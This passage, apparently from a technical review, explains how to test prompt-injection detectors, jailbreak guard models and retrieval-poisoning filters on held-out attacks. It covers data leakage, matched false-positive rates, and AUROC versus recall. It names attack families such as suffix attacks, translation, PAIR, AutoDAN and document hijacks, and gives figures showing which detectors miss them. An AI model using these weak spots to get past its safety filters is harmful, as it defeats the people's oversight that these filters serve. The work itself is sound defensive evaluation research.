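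So the four families are probably distinct for PromptGuard 2 and close to a single family for AdvGuard. In the two-signal model, the left-out family kept its trace. The 99.98% is good evidence that AdvGuard will catch another attack that sends many similar queries, but it isn't evidence about an attack that works differently.

Three checks could show whether attack families differ for a given defence. The first is to train the defence on a single family and test it on each of the others. If training on any one family is enough to catch the rest, leaving out one of four is not a demanding test. The second is to run a very simple detector alongside the defence, as the AdvGuard ablation in effect did. If the simple detector has high recall on the held-out family, that family is easy to spot by some property it shares with the others. The third is to build a filter that deliberately relies on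 an obvious trace of the known attacks. If its recall doesn't fall on the held-out attack, the test can't expose that shortcut in any other filter.

Showing that a classifier can tell the families apart isn't enough. Fomin's probes could tell datasets apart too, and families may differ in ways that don't affect the filter's score.

### Separating novelty from difficulty

A filter may have low recall on a held-out attack because the attack is unfamiliar, or because it is so close to harmless text that the filter would miss it even after training on it. To find out which, the tester can train a second copy of the defence with examples of the attack included, then compare the two copies on new examples of the attack.

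Take the invented filter from earlier, which had an in-distribution recall of 90% and a held-out recall of 55%. The second copy might turn out in either of these ways:

| | If the attack is mainly difficult | If the attack is mainly new |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on known attacks | 90% | 90% |
| Recall on the new attack, trained with it | 60% | 88% |
| Recall on the new attack, trained without it | 55% | 55% |
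| Drop from difficulty | 30 points | 2 points |
| Drop from novelty | 5 points | 33 points |

Held-out recall is 55% in both columns, but the remedies differ. More varied training data might help in the right-hand column, while the filter probably needs better information about the text in the left-hand one.

Chen and colleagues ran this comparison on a system that ranks news for individual readers. The attackers were publishers who used language models to reword headlines, trying to move their articles up the rankings without changing the facts. The defence, PACT, trains the recommender on reworded headlines from 16 sources and penalises it when the original and reworded versions of a headline get different scores. One of the attacks, LANCE, trains a language model on feedback about which rewordings gain the most places. To hold LANCE out, the researchers removed the two sources that used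 it, trained PACT again on the other 14 and tested it on LANCE. They kept the number of rewrites per article and the number of training steps the same, so a smaller training set can't explain the difference.

The measure is the average number of places an attacked article gained in a catalogue of 42,416, so lower is better. The three columns are three recommenders, and the baselines are earlier methods that also train on reworded text:

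| Defence | NAML | NRMS | LSTUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,443.6 | 2,274.6 | 958.9 |
| SheepDog-adapted (baseline) | 713.4 | 1,692.8 | 533.5 |
| Source Bias (baseline) | 632.0 | 1,758.0 | 565.2 |
| PACT trained without LANCE | 298.5 | 1,354.2 | 128.4 |
| PACT trained with LANCE | 204.8 | 1,270.8 | 50.2 |

With the NRMS recommender, LANCE gained 1,354.2 places against PACT when PACT had not trained on it, and 1,270.8 when it had. Only the difference of 83.4 places is due to LANCE being new to PACT. The rest is mostly due to LANCE being hard to defend against even after training on it. Someone who saw only the 1,354.2 figure might have blamed nearly all of it on poor generalisation.

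PACT still outperformed both baselines after the removal. It did so again when Chen and colleagues removed and tested a different attack, ATR-2FT, which brought the total to six combinations of attack and recommender. Across these six, leaving out the tested attack worsened PACT's result by 77.1 to 93.7 places. PACT also had the lowest share of cases in which an article moved up at all, although the narrowest margin was 53.8% against 54.1%. All figures are averages over five runs, and the researchers give no significance test for this comparison.

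This is a fairly mild holdout because LANCE and ATR-2FT both train a language model to gain ranking positions with the help of a recommender, and PACT still trained on one whenever the researchers removed the other. The study also measures ranking positions, so its results can't be read as a filter's recall. But its design would transfer easily to a text filter, and researchers could use it to answer a question that a single held-out score doesn't.

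### Rotating the held-out family or sealing one attack

Fomin and the AdvGuard researchers both rotated what they left out. Rotation gives a result for every family, which shows how much the score depends on which one is held out, and it wastes no data. However, it requires one training run per family. Fomin reports that each run took minutes with logistic regression, but points out that rotation could be impractical for a large model that needs fine-tuning. It is also impossible for a released guard model that the tester can't retrain.

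A more serious weakness is that rotation resets what the computer has learned but not what the designers have learned. By the end, they have seen every family, and if they choose features, write rules or pick settings after looking at the results, every family has influenced the design. In a small example from Fomin's study, the probes for the Gemma and Qwen models read the network layer and text position that gave the best accuracy on left-out datasets. This kind of choice can matter. For Llama, where the study kept a default setting, accuracy varied from 71.6% to 82.3% across the layers and positions tried. The reported held-out scores for Gemma and Qwen are therefore probably a little too high, and the true gaps a little wider.

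A sealed attack is one that someone outside the design team sets aside before the work begins. The team runs the finished defence on it once, so it can't influence their design decisions or the trained weights. But a single attack may be unusually easy or hard, even if the test includes thousands of examples of it. A sensible compromise is to hold out each known attack family in turn during development and keep one or more sealed attacks for the end.

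Testers should also choose the held-out attack before anyone has scored a defence on it. A tester who tries ten attacks and keeps the one that a rival's defence performs worst against biases the comparison, even if neither team saw the attack during design.

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) came close to a sealed test. Its detector flags product listings and web pages written to persuade a language model to rank them first. A second language model, the judge, scores each text for five persuasive devices, such as appeals to authority or attacks on competitors, and two simpler checks look for unnatural strings and exaggerated relevance. At a false-positive rate of 1.2%, the detector caught 89.6% and 96.2% of two kinds of attack generated by the CORE method. These are in-distribution recalls, because the thresholds came from other examples of the same attacks.

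The researchers then fixed all the thresholds and tried other attacks. Before computing results on nine further rewriting methods, they recorded in version control which ones the detector should flag. On six more attacks, which added text to a listing, recall ranged from 0.8% for claims that the product suited every possible use to 100% for fake endorsements by authorities and for fake popularity. Holding out only one of these six could have made the detector look perfect or useless. The two attacks with 100% recall are also the ones that most directly match devices the judge checked for.

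### How the attack gets back into the design

The most obvious leak is through the training data, and it is hard to rule out for a guard model built on a language model whose training data is not public. A less obvious leak can occur when the same language model writes both the training attacks and the held-out attacks, because they may share similar phrasing. Chen and colleagues used Gemma models to write the test headlines, so they barred every Gemma model from producing or screening the defence's training data. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to generate the attacks, rank the listings and judge them. They acknowledge that a judge may more easily recognise attacks from its own model family, and a partial check with the larger GPT-4o doesn't remove that concern.

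Information about a held-out attack can leak into hand-written rules even when nothing is trained. If a replacement table for input normalisation is copied from the program that generates the held-out attack, that attack is a known one. Yu and colleagues tested a similar case as a baseline, a pattern filter using 20 patterns published in the appendix of the CORE paper. It caught 88.9% of one kind of CORE attack but only 34.4% of the other, and it blocked 19.6% of harmless texts. It would be misleading to report the 88.9% as recall on an unseen attack.

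When the filter is a language model following instructions, the wording of its prompt works like a rule. Yu and colleagues give published sources for each of the five devices in the judge's instructions. The CORE paper is among the sources for two of them, comparisons with competitors and step-by-step arguments towards a verdict. Recall depended mostly on these two. Without the step-by-step arguments, recall on the two kinds of CORE attack fell to 58.7% and 40.1%, while removing any of the three devices without a CORE source left it unchanged. The judge never trained on CORE attacks, but its instructions drew on a description of them. A fair held-out test needs an attack that whoever wrote the prompt hadn't read about.

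Knowledge of the held-out attack can also influence the choice of threshold, which is easy to overlook. Yu and colleagues' detector caught 89.6% and 96.2% of the two kinds of CORE attack at any threshold on the judge's score from 0.54 to 0.59, but only 46% and 42% at 0.60. A designer who had seen the test attacks would know to stay below 0.60. The researchers also tried their check for unnatural strings on attacks from another study. With the threshold carried over from their own data, the check caught 22% of these attacks, with a false-positive rate of 0.23%. When they set the threshold on the new texts, allowing 1% false positives, recall was between 23% and 63%, depending on the model behind the attack. They rightly call this a diagnostic result that no one could obtain in deployment.

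Redesigning a detector after seeing test results can undo a careful split. Yu and colleagues disclose that they had already run their original detector on the test set when a planned comparison showed that it did better without one of its signals, which measured how similar a listing was to its competitors. They dropped the signal and chose a new threshold on the validation data. With the signal, recall on the test attacks had been 81.4% and 71.4%. Having seen those results probably biased the final ones only slightly, because the validation data clearly favoured the same change, and the paper reports both versions so readers can judge for themselves.

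A decision to keep part of a defence can also depend on the test attacks. Yu and colleagues found that their authority device added nothing on CORE attacks and that removing it would cut the full detector's false positives from 1.2% to 0.5%. They kept it partly because it targets the fake endorsements among their later test attacks. That may well be the right choice for a product, but those attacks have then influenced the design.

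The last leak happens during the test itself. Benchmarks of disguised requests often store the plain request next to the disguised one, and test code may pass the plain one to the defence by mistake. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on WildGuard, a guard model that reads text. It blocked 28 to 30 out of 100 attacks when it read what the attacker had sent, but 98 when it read the plain request behind each attack, which a deployed filter would never receive.

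This leak can happen even when the tester is careful. Zhang and colleagues traced it to one defence's reference code, which fills every stage from a single prompt field and so can't keep the two versions apart. They found the same flaw in four other released test programs. The effect was large for a guard model, smaller for a defence that rechecks the model's answer, and absent for one that takes a majority vote over several answers. A leak that helps some defences more than others can create a false ranking reversal or hide a real one.

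### An attack can be new to one defence and known to another

An attack can be held out for one defence but not for another. PACT's full training set included headlines from LANCE, while the two baselines had trained only on general changes of style. Comparing them on LANCE would therefore test PACT on a known attack and the baselines on an unseen one. Using the version of PACT trained without LANCE is fairer, and gives better evidence that PACT's lead doesn't depend on having seen the attack.

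Testers often can't keep the held-out attack out of a released detector's training data. Fomin compared the probes with several released detectors, including two already fine-tuned on collections of prompt injections. Fomin could keep each dataset out of the probes' training, but couldn't control what the other detectors had trained on. If one of them does well on a dataset, it may have generalised well or it may have trained on the same examples.

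If the defences can be retrained, the cleanest solution is to train them all without the held-out attack. Otherwise the tester can look for an attack that appeared after all the defences were finished. This rules out exact copies of the attack in the training data, but the method may still not be new, since many new attacks rework old ones. If neither option is available, the report should state for each defence whether the attack was known, held out or of unknown status. A ranking that mixes these categories shouldn't count as a result about unseen attacks.

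### Held-out attacks age

An attack is no longer held out once its results affect the filter's design. If a team sees low recall, adds a rule and runs the same attack again, the second score measures in-distribution recall, even if every test text is new. A team that tries 20 versions of a filter and keeps the one with the best score on the held-out attack has also tuned the filter to that attack, even without training on it.

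Yu and colleagues met this problem when their detector missed nearly all the texts claiming that a product suited every use. Because they had found the weakness on test data, they didn't add a component to catch these texts. They write that any such component needs new data for its design and calibration. An operator with a live product will usually want to fix the weakness straight away, which is reasonable as long as the team then treats the attack as known and finds another one to hold out.

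Once an attack is published, other teams can add its examples to their training data or mention it in a prompt, so an attack that was unseen for one generation of filters may be familiar to the next. Old held-out attacks are still useful for checking that an update hasn't weakened a defence against something it used to catch. To make a new claim about unseen attacks, the team needs an attack that hasn't influenced any of its decisions, which is much easier to establish with a dated record of who saw which attack.

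## Comparing defences at the same false-positive rate

Recall on held-out attacks, like any recall figure, means little without the false-positive rate. A filter that blocks every text has perfect recall on every attack, and one that blocks 80% of texts at random catches about 80% of the texts in any attack.

Comparing defences at different false-positive rates can hide a ranking reversal. In the two-signal model, defence A catches 23% of held-out attacks and defence B catches 57%, both at a false-positive rate of 1%. With a looser threshold that blocks 10% of harmless texts, A would catch 62% of held-out attacks and look better than B on both attacks, although the score it gives each text is unchanged.

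### Released detectors at their own thresholds

Fomin ran two released prompt-injection detectors, ProtectAI Guard v2 and Deepset v2, at the thresholds they came with. Both are fine-tuned versions of the same small language model, yet they behave very differently. The last column is the Llama probe, tested on each dataset when that dataset was left out of its training:

| | ProtectAI | Deepset | Probe |
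|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 0.0% | 99.8% | 67.0% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 73.6% | 96.6% | 68.0% |
| Indirect injections caught | 8.0% | over 99.9% | 68.0% |
| Extraction attempts caught | 100.0% | 100.0% | 79.0% |
| Harmless texts blocked | 4.2% | 82.4% | 6.5% |

Deepset has the highest or joint-highest recall in every row, but it blocks 82.4% of harmless text, so it is unusable at this threshold. It might still be useful at a much higher one, which the study doesn't report. ProtectAI's designers built it to find injections, so its zero recall on plain harmful requests, which contain none, matters less. Its 8% recall on indirect injections is a more serious failure because those are the kind of attack it was built to find.

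For PromptGuard 2, Fomin also moved the probe's threshold until both detectors blocked the same share of harmless text:

| | PromptGuard 2 | Probe, default threshold | Probe, matched threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 36.7% | 69.7% | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 48.5% | 71.2% | 20.4% |
| Indirect injections caught | 37.3% | 66.7% | 20.5% |
| Extraction attempts caught | 100.0% | 79.2% | 11.5% |
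| Harmless texts blocked | 0.4% | 6.8% | 0.4% |

At its default threshold, the probe seems to beat PromptGuard 2 on three of the four kinds of attack. When both have the same false-positive rate, the probe leads only on harmful requests. Matching the rates doesn't always change which defence does better, though. Llama Guard blocks 3.0% of harmless texts, and at that rate the probe still caught 60.4% of indirect injections, compared with 27.4% for Llama Guard.

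Some filters, such as a language model asked to judge prompts in words, have no threshold to adjust. Each instruction gives the model one fixed false-positive rate, so the tester has to adjust the other defence to match it. Fomin tried four instructions, and the model's recall on indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%. The instruction that gave 93% also made the model block 18.9% of harmless texts overall, and 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. At a false-positive rate of about 3.5%, the probe caught 68.2% of the indirect injections and the best usable judge caught 46.0%.

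*NormDetect* (2026) applies the same adjustment to detectors of machine-written text. At its own threshold, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 21 of 7,521 human-written documents, 2.8 times the intended rate. The researchers then moved NormDetect's threshold until it also flagged 21. NormDetect caught 61.2% of machine-written texts and Fast-DetectGPT caught 60.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

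### Setting the threshold and freezing it

It is better to fix the false-positive rate before the test than to repair a mismatch afterwards. The usual procedure, which Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write out formally, goes like this:

1. Choose α, the share of harmless texts that the operator can afford to block.
2. Score a set of harmless texts with the finished defence, and set the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of those scores. With 1,000 texts and an α of 1%, ten of them score above it.
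3. Freeze the threshold.
4. Score a different set of harmless texts, as close as possible to real traffic, and record the share above the threshold. This is the realised false-positive rate.
5. Score the held-out attacks and record recall for each attack family.

Both defences go through the same steps with the same texts. They must block the same share of harmless text, which usually requires different thresholds because 0.5 on one filter can be as strict as 0.9 on another.

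The right α depends on how rare attacks are. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), 89.3% of a fine-tuned prompt-injection detector's alarms are correct when one text in ten is an attack. At the same threshold, only 7.0% are correct when one text in a thousand is an attack. *Gate AI* (2026) sets α at 1% because operators report that users ignore or bypass a detector if false alarms are more frequent than that.

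Step 4 needs fresh texts because a threshold always looks well placed on the texts used to set it, and a deployed filter's threshold has to be set in advance. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports recall at a 1% false-positive rate with thresholds picked on the same harmless texts it uses for evaluation, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors.

If the realised rate is far from α, the comparison is no longer matched, even though both teams followed the same rule. There is no agreed limit for "far". *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies how updating a language model affects filters that read its activations. It counts a filter as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. *Gate AI* has a check that needs no attack texts. It finds the threshold that would give the target rate on each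 source of text separately, then looks at how widely those thresholds spread. If they spread widely, one threshold can't suit every source.

### A 5% budget on real users' prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested how well thresholds set on curated harmless text carry over to real use. They set the thresholds to allow 5% false positives on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions. They then measured the actual false-positive rate on ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real chatbot users.

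One of their detectors, MTK, compares a prompt's internal representation in a language model with those of 1,600 stored prompts, half harmless and half malicious. Across four language models, its false-positive rate on ToxicChat was 11.6%, 23.6%, 25.2% and 27.2%. The small sample used to set the threshold, 200 prompts, does not explain these rates, because chance would rarely push the rate above about 9%, and thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave lower rates. Three of the other four detectors also exceeded the 5% target on every model.

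Part of the reason is that MTK's stored harmless prompts include some from Dolly. Other Dolly prompts resemble them and get low scores, so the threshold ends up too low for everyone else. A supervised linear probe trained on the same bank had the same problem. For both detectors on Llama-2, this table gives the realised rate on ToxicChat and the average recall over twelve families of jailbreak:

| Threshold set on | MTK, harmless blocked | MTK, recall | Probe, harmless blocked | Probe, recall |
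|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 23.6% | 96.5% | 19.8% | 95.4% |
| ToxicChat | 5.4% | 57.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |

Both detectors look excellent with the Dolly thresholds, and MTK looks marginally better than the probe. When the thresholds are set on real users' prompts instead, MTK loses about 40 points of recall and falls well behind the probe. On Llama-3, however, MTK stayed ahead of the probe with either threshold.

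Two defences that rely on different signals can respond differently to the same change in harmless text. Suppose that in the two-signal model, real users' harmless texts average 1 on the trace instead of 0. B ignores the trace and still blocks 1% of them, but A now blocks 6%. Resetting A's threshold to get back to 1% would cut its recall from 94% to 79% on the known attack and from 23% to 7% on the held-out attack. A test that used only tidy harmless text would therefore have overstated A's recall at a 1% false-positive rate on both attacks.

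### High AUROC, almost no recall

AUROC does not remove the need to compare defences at the same false-positive rate, because it averages the detection rate over every possible false-positive rate, including rates that no operator would accept. Suppose every text in an attack family scores higher than exactly 92% of harmless texts. The family's AUROC is 0.92, which most people would call good, but a threshold that flags only 5% of harmless texts misses the entire family.

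Something similar happened to MTK. The table covers five of the twelve families, with the threshold set on ToxicChat to give a 5% false-positive rate. None of the twelve is in MTK's bank of stored prompts.

| Attack family | AUROC, Llama-2 | Recall, Llama-2 | AUROC, Llama-3 | Recall, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added suffixes (SAA) | 0.942 | 11.4% | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Translation (Zulu) | 0.902 | 3.4% | 0.975 | 75.2% |
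| Split-up requests (DrAttack) | 0.922 | 58.4% | 0.960 | 86.2% |
| Refined by another model (PAIR) | 0.936 | 76.8% | 0.956 | 82.8% |
| Evolved templates (AutoDAN) | 0.969 | 93.6% | 0.984 | 95.6% |
| Average of all twelve | 0.935 | 57.0% | 0.962 | 74.2% |

On Llama-2, SAA has a higher AUROC than PAIR but less than a sixth of PAIR's recall. The SAA texts have nearly identical scores, just under the threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues lowered the threshold slightly, the realised false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6% and recall on SAA jumped from 11.4% to 100%. The 11.4% figure is therefore fragile, because a slightly different sample of harmless prompts could have set the threshold low enough to catch every SAA text. The 0.2% recall on Llama-3 was more stable.

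This also happened with detectors other than MTK. The researchers tested four detectors that read a language model's internals, each on four models. In 11 of the 16 detector-model pairs, at least one family with 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but recall below 20%.

The choice of α can also decide which defence wins. On Llama-3:

| | AUROC | Recall at a 5% target | Recall at a 1% target |
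|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |

The two defences had similar realised false-positive rates, at 3.2% and 3.0% for the 5% target and 0.6% and 0.4% for the 1% target. MTK has a higher AUROC than the probe and higher recall at the 5% target, but far lower recall at the 1% target. The realised rates at the 1% target are uncertain because they rest on only two or three blocked prompts out of 500, but the gap in recall is large. An operator who needs a false-positive rate of about 1% should choose the probe here, even though MTK is ahead on the other two measures. Because the ranking depends on the target rate α, testers should set α before they see any results, so that they can't pick whichever rate favours the defence they prefer.

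### Covering one family at the expense of others

If a detector misses SAA, the obvious remedy is to show it some SAA. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's stored malicious prompts with new ones built like SAA attacks, kept the bank the same size and reset the threshold to the same 5% target. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. Each cell gives recall on SAA, then average recall on the other eleven families:

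| Language model | Ordinary replacements | SAA-like replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0%, 55.5% | 70.6%, 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2%, 78.9% | 100.0%, 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 0.9%, 55.9% | 100.0%, 49.2% |
| Mistral | 35.7%, 41.7% | 32.4%, 9.5% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, which version of the detector ranks higher depends on whether it is tested on SAA or on the other eleven attack families. The version with SAA-like prompts in its bank catches every SAA attack, but it catches six or seven percentage points fewer attacks from the other families, which are still absent from the bank. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since on Llama-2 adding the prompts improved SAA detection with almost no loss on the other families. On Mistral, adding them made both figures worse.

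Resetting the threshold kept the false-positive rate fixed. Otherwise, one version might have caught more attacks only because it blocked more prompts overall, including harmless ones, and nobody could have told whether the new examples had improved the detector.

### Frozen and re-tuned thresholds

If the threshold is frozen beforehand, the test measures what the operator wants to know, which is how much of the attack the filter would have blocked on the day the attack appeared.

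Re-tuning the threshold on the held-out attack shows whether the filter's scores can separate the attack from harmless text at all. This is useful for diagnosis, because a misplaced threshold is much easier to fix than scores that can't separate the two. But the result isn't held-out recall, because re-tuning uses the attack to set the threshold. The difference can be large. In Fomin's study, the best threshold for a left-out dataset varied from 0.01 to 0.73.

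An option between these two is to reset the threshold using only harmless text from the new setting. This is realistic because an operator who moves a filter from chat prompts to emails can collect ordinary emails and reset the threshold before any attack arrives. Measuring recall at the new threshold shows the operator what to expect after this adjustment.

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, compared the frozen and reset thresholds for three released detectors: ProtectAI's and two sizes of Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas froze each detector's threshold at a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary direct prompts, then tested it on other material. Some of the attacks were jailbreaks. Others were indirect injections placed in documents, including "hijacks", which change what the model does without containing anything harmful themselves. The miss rate, which is one minus recall, ranged from 1% to 97%:

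| Detector | Attack | Missed | Harmless texts blocked | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | Jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.3% | 0.986 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, large | Jailbreaks | 1.0% | 16.6% | 0.993 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, small | Jailbreaks | 8.3% | 19.6% | 0.955 |
| ProtectAI | Hijacks | 69.3% | 39.7% | 0.424 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, large | Hijacks | 69.3% | 14.5% | 0.625 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, small | Hijacks | 96.7% | 2.7% | 0.585 |

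The two ends of that range aren't directly comparable. The filter that missed 1% of jailbreaks also blocked 16.6% of harmless texts, so its low miss rate is partly due to a loose threshold. ProtectAI missed more jailbreaks but stayed close to its target false-positive rate, and we can't tell from the table which filter would do better if both had the same false-positive rate. On hijacks, ProtectAI and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 have the same miss rate, but ProtectAI blocks nearly three times as many harmless documents. It also blocks a larger share of the harmless documents than of the attacks.

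For hijacks, resetting the threshold to allow 1% false positives on the harmless documents raised the three detectors' miss rates to 99.3%, 96.0% and 100%. At the frozen thresholds, they had caught some attacks only because they blocked so many documents of all kinds. No threshold would make these detectors useful against hijacks, so fixing them would require improving the scores they assign.

Biswas also tested a language model as a judge, using the probability it gave to the answer "yes" as the score. The judge missed 80.5% of hijacks and blocked only 0.1% of harmless documents, well below the 1% target, but its AUROC was 0.909. Biswas's conclusion that the scores still separate the classes and only the threshold is wrong is probably too optimistic. If the scores for hijacks and harmless documents were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.909 would give a recall of about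 33% at a 1% false-positive rate, so the judge would still miss about two thirds of attacks after the threshold was reset. The study doesn't report the judge's actual recall at a reset threshold.

When the detectors missed an attack, they usually scored it as almost certainly harmless. Biswas averaged one minus the attack probability over the missed attacks, and the result was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it. This is partly because the three released detectors had frozen thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028, so any attack they missed had to score near zero. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the typical missed attack scored well under the threshold, at roughly 0.001 to 0.007. Sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer, as BanglaVeilGuard does, would not help much here, because these attacks don't get uncertain scores.

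*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* counts a filter as blinded to a category of attack only if recall falls by at least 10 points at both the frozen threshold and a threshold reset on harmless text. If recall falls only at the frozen threshold, the operator can repair the loss by resetting the threshold.

### Removing one cue from an attack

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) studies filters that protect language models that look up documents before answering. An attacker can plant documents that contain a false answer to a chosen question, and the filter is supposed to remove them before the model reads them. The two attacks differ only in one cue, which the researchers removed on purpose.

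Many evaluations use planted passages from an attack called PoisonedRAG, whose code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every passage. Kumar and Sahaym deleted that question and changed nothing else. The search system still retrieved 93% of the passages, so most of the attack still reached the filter. They then tested their own re-implementation of RAGuard, a published filter that uses a document's similarity to the question as one of its signals:

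| | With the question | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.953 | 0.758 |
| Missed at the deployed threshold | 19.1% | 76.3% |
| Harmless documents blocked at that threshold | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| Missed at a matched 5% false-positive rate | 21.6% | 79.6% |

The question acted as a trace, as the two-signal model defines it. Because the false-positive rate hardly moved, the extra misses can't come from a stricter threshold. The bottom row confirms this, and the fall in AUROC shows that the scores themselves became less informative.

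A filter that Kumar and Sahaym trained failed differently. It had learned that planted medical documents tend to be short. When they removed that cue by padding the documents with meaningless filler to match the lengths of clean ones, the filter's AUROC was 0.953, the same as RAGuard's before the deletion. But at its deployed threshold it missed 98.6% of planted documents and blocked almost no clean ones. At a matched 5% false-positive rate it missed 32.1%. Kumar and Sahaym call this calibration collapse: the scores still rank documents usefully, but the threshold is in the wrong place. In signal collapse, the ranking itself falls to chance and no threshold can help. Two filters with the same AUROC of 0.953 can therefore miss 19% or 99% of an attack at the thresholds their operators would use.

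Of the 21 evaluations of such filters that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 gave no false-positive rate at the deployed threshold. The researchers do not count a filter as a detector if it catches every attack but blocks more than half of clean documents. Their own early draft reported almost no misses for a filter called DRS, but a fault in their re-implementation was making it block 94.5% of clean medical documents. After they fixed the fault, DRS blocked 3.5% of clean documents and missed 70% of the planted ones.

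## Checking that a reversed ranking is real

Percentages from two tests can show a reversed ranking even when the defences are equally good. The second test may be too small to tell them apart, or it may contain a different mix of harmful and harmless text. Both problems affect one of the most striking published examples.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten released guard models once on each of 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from published collections of jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and ordinary conversation. Young wrote the other 145 for the study, in nine categories. The two largest present a request as academic research (47 prompts) or as corporate business (28), and the others have about ten prompts each. Because the new prompts had never been published, they should be equally unfamiliar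 to all ten models, at least as exact texts.

Young compares nine of the models on both sets. The first two columns below give accuracy, which is the share of all prompts, harmful and harmless, that a model judged correctly. The last column gives accuracy on harmless prompts only.

| Model | Published prompts | New prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
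| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B (IBM) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% |
| ShieldGemma-2B (Google) | 66.2% | 27.6% | 94.3% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B (NVIDIA) | 64.8% | 24.1% | 89.8% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B (Meta) | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| ShieldGemma-9B (Google) | 57.5% | 29.7% | 95.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B (Meta) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 97.3% |

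Qwen3Guard drops from first place to fifth, while LlamaGuard-3-1B rises from sixth to first. A rank correlation is 1 if the models are in the same order in both columns and −1 if the orders are opposite. Here it is about 0.10, so the ranking on published prompts seems almost useless for predicting the ranking on new ones.

### Why a small gap can mislead

Young concludes that the ability to generalise should be the main criterion for choosing a guard model, and measures it by the gap between the two columns. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B has the smallest gap, at 6.5 points, followed by LlamaGuard-3-1B at 9.9. Young suggests that these two may be better choices than Qwen3Guard where operators expect new attacks.

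But these two models also mishandle 34% and 36% of harmless prompts, which few operators would accept. A small gap only means that a model performs similarly on both sets, so a model that does poorly on both can have a very small gap.

The gap also depends on the share of harmless prompts in each set, which can change a filter's score even if the filter treats familiar and unfamiliar attacks the same way. Young's totals imply that the published set has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, while the new set has 135 and 10. (The paper's list of sources adds up to 100 more harmless prompts than its totals, so these counts are an inference.) A filter that let everything through would score 38.5% on the published set and 6.9% on the new one, a drop of nearly 32 points. A filter that blocked everything would go from 61.5% to 93.1% and beat every model in the table on new prompts.

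Recall would be a better basis for comparison. Young doesn't report it separately for the two sets, but we can estimate it by assuming that each model did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts overall:

| Model | Estimated recall, published | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 85% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 83% | 44% |
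| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59% | 50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 50% | 49% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 49% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 49% | 23% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 33% | 25% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 22% | 19% |

The rank correlation between these columns is about 0.6, which means the harmless prompts caused much of the apparent disorder. LlamaGuard-3-8B's gap of 26 points almost disappears, because the model caught few attacks of either kind. Qwen3Guard's gap grows slightly, from 57 points to about 61.

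### Three models with similar accuracy on harmless prompts

Among the stronger models, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite-Guardian-3.3 have the most similar false-positive rates, each judging between 88% and 92% of harmless prompts correctly. They score 91.0, 87.1 and 84.8 respectively on the published prompts but 33.8, 41.5 and 46.9 on the new ones, which exactly reverses their order.

The change of mix can't explain why Qwen3Guard falls behind the other two. It judged 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly, so its recall on the new attacks is between 29% and 36%, depending on how many of the ten harmless prompts it judged correctly. The corresponding ranges are 37% to 44% for WildGuard and 43% to 50% for Granite-Guardian-3.3.

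Granite-Guardian-3.3 effectively uses a slightly looser threshold than Qwen3Guard, because it misclassifies 12.0% of harmless prompts compared with Qwen3Guard's 8.8%. If scores were normally distributed with equal spread, loosening Qwen3Guard's threshold to match that 12.0% error rate would raise its estimated recall on new attacks from 30% to about 36%, still below Granite-Guardian-3.3's 44%. WildGuard doesn't need this adjustment, since it also makes fewer errors than Qwen3Guard on harmless prompts.

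A more serious problem is that nearly all the harmless prompts are ordinary conversation. Granite-Guardian-3.3 may simply be more likely to flag anything that mentions security or fraud, including honest questions from a company's own staff. That would raise both its recall on the new attacks and its false-positive rate on similar harmless text, and ten harmless prompts are far too few to test this.

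### Is the difference larger than chance?

A test set is a sample of the prompts a tester could have written, and another sample would give slightly different scores. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from one sample to the next. For an accuracy p on n independent prompts, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Qwen3Guard's 33.8% on 145 prompts has a standard error of 3.9 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 26% to 42%.

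If the two scores came from independent samples, the standard error of their difference would be the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors:

| Comparison on the new prompts | Difference | Standard error | Ratio |
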